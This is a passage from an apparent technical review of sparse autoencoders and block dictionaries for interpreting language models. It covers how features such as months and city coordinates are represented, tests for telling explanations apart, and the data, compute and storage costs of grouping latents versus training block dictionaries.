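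January occurs with February and December more often than with August. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve month directions formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. Each month is a separate feature that is either present or absent. The model is given no calendar and does no computation with dates.

The circle of months depends on compression. As Prieto and colleagues gave the autoencoder more dimensions, the months became almost perpendicular to one another and their order disappeared, but the Roman numerals from one to ten stayed in order.

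Other words form clusters that a grouping method could easily merge by mistake. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames help to reconstruct one another, and in 81% of the samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. These words are separate by construction, but they would look closely related on any measure of co-activation. Because the true features are known, the set-up would be a good test for false merging.

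Prieto and colleagues do not claim that all shapes arise this way. They distinguish features that mark the presence of something from features that encode a value, such as a coordinate. To study the second kind, they trained a network to predict the direction of one American city from another (Seattle is north-west of Denver, for example). Each pair of cities occurred only once, so the data contained no correlations to copy. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98, so the network had learned the cities' locations.

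The network also relied on this map. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when Prieto and colleagues kept only the two coordinate directions, and to 22.4% when they removed only those two. Results were similar for a circle in a network trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock.

Part of the disagreement is about how to count features. Prieto and colleagues describe the clock circle as two one-dimensional features, the sine and cosine of an angle. Engels and colleagues' definition makes it a single two-dimensional feature because the sine and cosine depend on each other. The circle's geometry and use are the same under either description.

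### Telling the explanations apart

Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether a shape matches the co-occurrences in the training data. If it does, correlations between separate features may explain it. If the shape appears without such correlations, the network has probably learned a value. This test is hard to apply to months, because neighbouring months tend to co-occur and are also close in value.

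Earlier results on calendar features differ between models. GPT-2 represents weekdays in a circle but cannot do calendar arithmetic, which is consistent with the circle coming from word statistics. Mistral can do the arithmetic, and moving its activation around the circle changes the answer. Mistral's circle may also have come from word statistics and become useful later, so testing where a shape comes from cannot replace intervening on it to see whether the model uses it.

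Retraining would give better evidence for continuous features such as hue. If the atomic theory is right, repeated runs should find the same colour latents, covering the same ranges of hues. If the colours form one continuous surface, the boundaries between latents should move from run to run, because there is less reason for them to fall in the same places. The overall match rate of 70% cannot distinguish these views, because the unmatched latents might be exactly those that cover manifolds. Months are less suitable, since each of the twelve names can have its own latent under either view.

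Researchers could test a block like the one for calendar words by retraining the dictionary with more blocks but the same number of directions per block. If the weekdays move to a block of their own, the original dictionary had combined them with the months because it had too few blocks. They could also move an activation from Monday to Tuesday within the block and check whether predictions about months or seasons change. If only the predicted day changes, the weekdays are a separate feature in practice, even if they share a block with other calendar words.

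## What each approach costs in data and computation

Several of these tests require retraining a dictionary. With a large language model, most of the computation goes into producing the activations, so researchers who save them can train further dictionaries with much less. Grouping also avoids most of the computation, but only if someone has already trained a suitable SAE.

### Producing activations

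To train a dictionary on one layer, researchers run the language model over hundreds of millions of tokens. Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing Mistral 7B's layer 8 activations for a million tokens took about 25 times as long as their block model's forward and backward passes on those activations. The ratio should be similar for an ordinary SAE with as many latents, since its encoder and decoder are the same size.

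Dalili and Mahdavi timed a full pass through Mistral, but the activations they needed depend only on the first eight of its 32 layers. Stopping after the eighth layer would lower the ratio to about 6. The ratio also depends on the size of the language model. For GPT-2 and a dictionary of 24,576 directions, the two computations require about the same number of multiplications.

If the training passes take 1 unit of computation and generating the activations takes 25, a single run takes 26. Dalili and Mahdavi compared 13 combinations of block width and sparsity on GPT-2. At that ratio, the same comparison on Mistral would take 338 units if the activations were generated again for every run, but 38 if they were stored and reused. With stored activations, each new block size would add about 4% of the first run's computation.

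Storage is the main obstacle. At 16 bits per number, 500 million Mistral activations from one layer take up 4.1 terabytes. Researchers can avoid storing them by training several dictionaries at once on the same stream of activations, but then they must choose all the block sizes in advance.

### Training the dictionary

Block models have not needed unusually large amounts of data or computation to train. In the main GPT-2 comparison, Dalili and Mahdavi trained every model on 300 million tokens, using a single Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU for each run.

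They also compared smaller block models with published SAEs that had twice as many decoder directions and twice as much training data. The GPT-2 block model trained on 150 million tokens and scored 97.1% on preserving GPT-2's predictions, against 98.0% for the SAE. The Mistral block model trained on 500 million tokens and slightly outscored its SAE. The designs also differed, so neither result shows that blocks learn from less data.

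### Does splitting a feature require more data?

Dalili and Mahdavi also have a theoretical argument that splitting can increase the amount of data needed. It starts with a feature that spans d dimensions, whose points all lie at distance t from the origin. Computing the d directions of greatest variance from n samples gives an estimate of its subspace. With probability at least 1 − δ, every point of the feature lies within ε of the estimated subspace if

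n ≥ 128 d² · ln(2D/δ) · (t/ε)²

where D is the dimension of the activations. The required number of samples grows with the square of d.

Now suppose that a dictionary has split the feature among N directions, with only one active at a time. Each sample goes to the direction that fits it best. For every direction to receive at least one sample with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples must satisfy

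n ≥ (N − 1) · ln(N(1 − δ)/δ)

This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which the last few coupons take the longest to find. By the covering bound, N grows exponentially with d, and so does the number of samples.

The table applies both formulas to 4,096-dimensional activations, with an error of 10% of the radius and a probability of 95%. The direction counts are the minimum needed to cover the whole sphere.

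| Dimensions spanned | Samples sufficient to estimate the subspace | Directions needed to cover the feature | Samples needed to reach every direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 610,000 | 16 | 86 |
| 3 | 1.4 million | 200 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 2.5 million | 2,350 | 25,000 |
| 8 | 9.8 million | 34 million | 690 million |

Under these assumptions, the subspace is easier to estimate than the split dictionary, as the argument is meant to establish, and by far more than the published formula suggests. Without noise, two points in different directions from the origin fix the plane of a circle exactly, and d random samples fix a d-dimensional subspace. Up to six dimensions, the formulas seem to show the opposite because the first gives a number of samples that is certainly enough, while the second gives a minimum, and the first is very loose.

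The assumptions differ greatly from real training conditions. Each sample contains a single feature, without noise, and the samples spread evenly over the full sphere. The split dictionary is already fixed, and learning a direction takes much more than reaching it once. The formulas also count only the inputs on which the feature is present. With either method, a feature that occurs in one token out of 100,000 appears in only 3,000 samples in a training set of 300 million tokens.

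Dalili and Mahdavi claim only that estimating a subspace can require fewer activations under the single-feature model. The argument gives some reason to expect that splitting a high-dimensional feature finely wastes data. But it doesn't measure the data or computation needed to train an SAE, and the trained SAEs examined so far show only moderate redundancy.

### Comparing millions of pairs

Grouping latents requires measuring how each pair is related, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary size. The Llama SAE that Bhalla and colleagues searched has 32,768 latents, which form about 537 million pairs. The GPT-4 SAE has 16 million latents, which form about 128 trillion.

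Cosine similarity is the least demanding measure because it uses only the decoder directions and doesn't require running the language model. A modern GPU can compute all the similarities between the 65,536 latents of a Mistral SAE in seconds. Engels and colleagues kept only the two nearest neighbours of each latent, which leaves at most 131,072 links to store.

Counting co-activations requires running the language model, but the counting itself takes little computation because the codes are sparse. A token with 64 active latents adds to the counts of only 2,016 pairs. Rarer latents require more tokens. In the Llama SAE, two unrelated latents of average frequency are both active on about four tokens in a million, so observing 100 co-activations takes about 26 million tokens, or about 5% of the SAE's training data.

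The Ising model requires much more computation because it estimates all the couplings together. Bhalla and colleagues describe their fitting procedure for the synthetic dictionary, whose 512 latents form only 130,816 pairs. For Llama, they report no preselection of latents, no sparse storage and no run time, so the amount of computation required is unknown.

For a rough estimate, suppose the fit uses 26 million tokens and evaluates the objective 1,000 times, enough for 100 steps at each of ten regularisation strengths. If each evaluation multiplies every token's on/off pattern by the full matrix of couplings, the fit takes about 14 times as much arithmetic as running Llama over the SAE's entire training set. The matrix takes up 4.3 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, and the optimiser, L-BFGS, uses another 86 gigabytes to store a history of ten steps.

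There are three ways to reduce this cost:

- **Using the sparsity of the codes.** Nearly all latents are off for any given token. The fit can compute the sum for a token with every latent off once per step, then correct it for the 64 latents that are on. The result is identical, but the arithmetic falls by a factor of about 500, to less than 3% of the cost of running Llama over the training set.
- **Preselecting latents.** Choosing 2,000 latents before the fit leaves 2 million pairs. But the Ising model can only discount indirect links through latents that it includes. In the earlier example of latents A, B and C, leaving out B would raise the A–C coupling from 0 to 0.66, so preselection can bring back false links.
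- **Keeping only strong links.** Discarding weak couplings after the fit makes clustering cheaper, but not the fit itself. To save on the fit, researchers could first count co-activations and then estimate couplings only for the most strongly related 1% of pairs, about 5.4 million. Pairs of rare latents that exclude each other would probably not make the list.

The first of these reductions makes even a full Ising fit feasible for a dictionary of this size, although the memory requirement remains. For millions of latents, some form of preselection seems unavoidable.

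### Public SAEs

If researchers have to train the SAE themselves, grouping takes at least as much computation as training a block dictionary, because they must train the SAE and then group its latents. With a public SAE, they can skip the training. By the Mistral figures, producing activations for 5% of the usual training tokens would take about 1.3 units, plus the computation for the grouping itself, compared with 26 units for a new dictionary.

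Many SAEs are publicly available. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models, Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3, Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope for the base versions of Qwen3. Goodfire also released SAEs for a much larger model in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Reusing existing SAEs is especially valuable for the 70B model, because each token takes roughly nine times as much computation as in the 8B model.

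He and colleagues also trained SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and promised to release the weights. To cover the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, they placed SAEs at three positions in each of its 28 layers, with two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity. That makes 336 SAEs if they trained every combination. Trying four block widths at each setting would require 1,344 block dictionaries, although one pass through the language model can supply activations for all the layers.

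There doesn't seem to be a comparable public collection of block dictionaries for language models. Dalili and Mahdavi have published their code, so other researchers can train their own dictionaries but would first have to generate the activations.

A public SAE may still be unsuitable. Qwen-Scope, for example, covers only the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, so it doesn't help researchers studying the output of the attention layers. The SAE's sparsity may also be wrong for grouping. In Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, groups were clearest within a limited range of sparsity, and changing the sparsity of a finished SAE requires retraining it.

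### Changing an assumption

The two approaches differ most in what a researcher has to redo after a poor choice:

| Change | Grouping latents | Training blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | Cluster the stored links again | Does not apply |
| Similarity measure | Recompute the links | Does not apply |
| Largest feature allowed | Cluster again | Train a new dictionary |
| Number of active latents or blocks | Train or find another SAE | Train a new dictionary |
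| Layer of the language model | Train or find another SAE | Train a new dictionary |

Most regrouping takes very little computation once the SAE's codes are saved. A list of a token's 64 active latents takes 128 bytes, compared with 8,192 bytes for a 16-bit Llama activation. The on/off codes for 26 million tokens therefore fit into 3.4 gigabytes, and a researcher can use them to try other co-activation measures without running Llama again.

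Block width is harder to choose, because the best width depended on the sparsity in Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2. With 120 active coordinates, blocks of eight directions had less absorption across concept families than blocks of six (5.1% against 25.5%), but with 240 they had more (50.5% against 36.6%). A width that works well in one setting may therefore need retesting in another.

Blocks of the wrong width do not always require retraining. If blocks are too wide, PCA can show which directions real inputs use. If they are too narrow, a researcher could group them by co-activation, as with latents. A dictionary of 4,096 blocks has 8.4 million pairs of blocks, 64 times fewer than the number of latent pairs in the Llama SAE.

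The time people spend inspecting clusters may matter more than the computation needed for regrouping. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,500 clusters to find five circles, which would take about 21 hours at 30 seconds per cluster. Regrouping with a new threshold takes little computation, but it can change many clusters, which someone then has to inspect again. Block dictionaries require similar work after each retraining, because someone has to find the interesting blocks among thousands.
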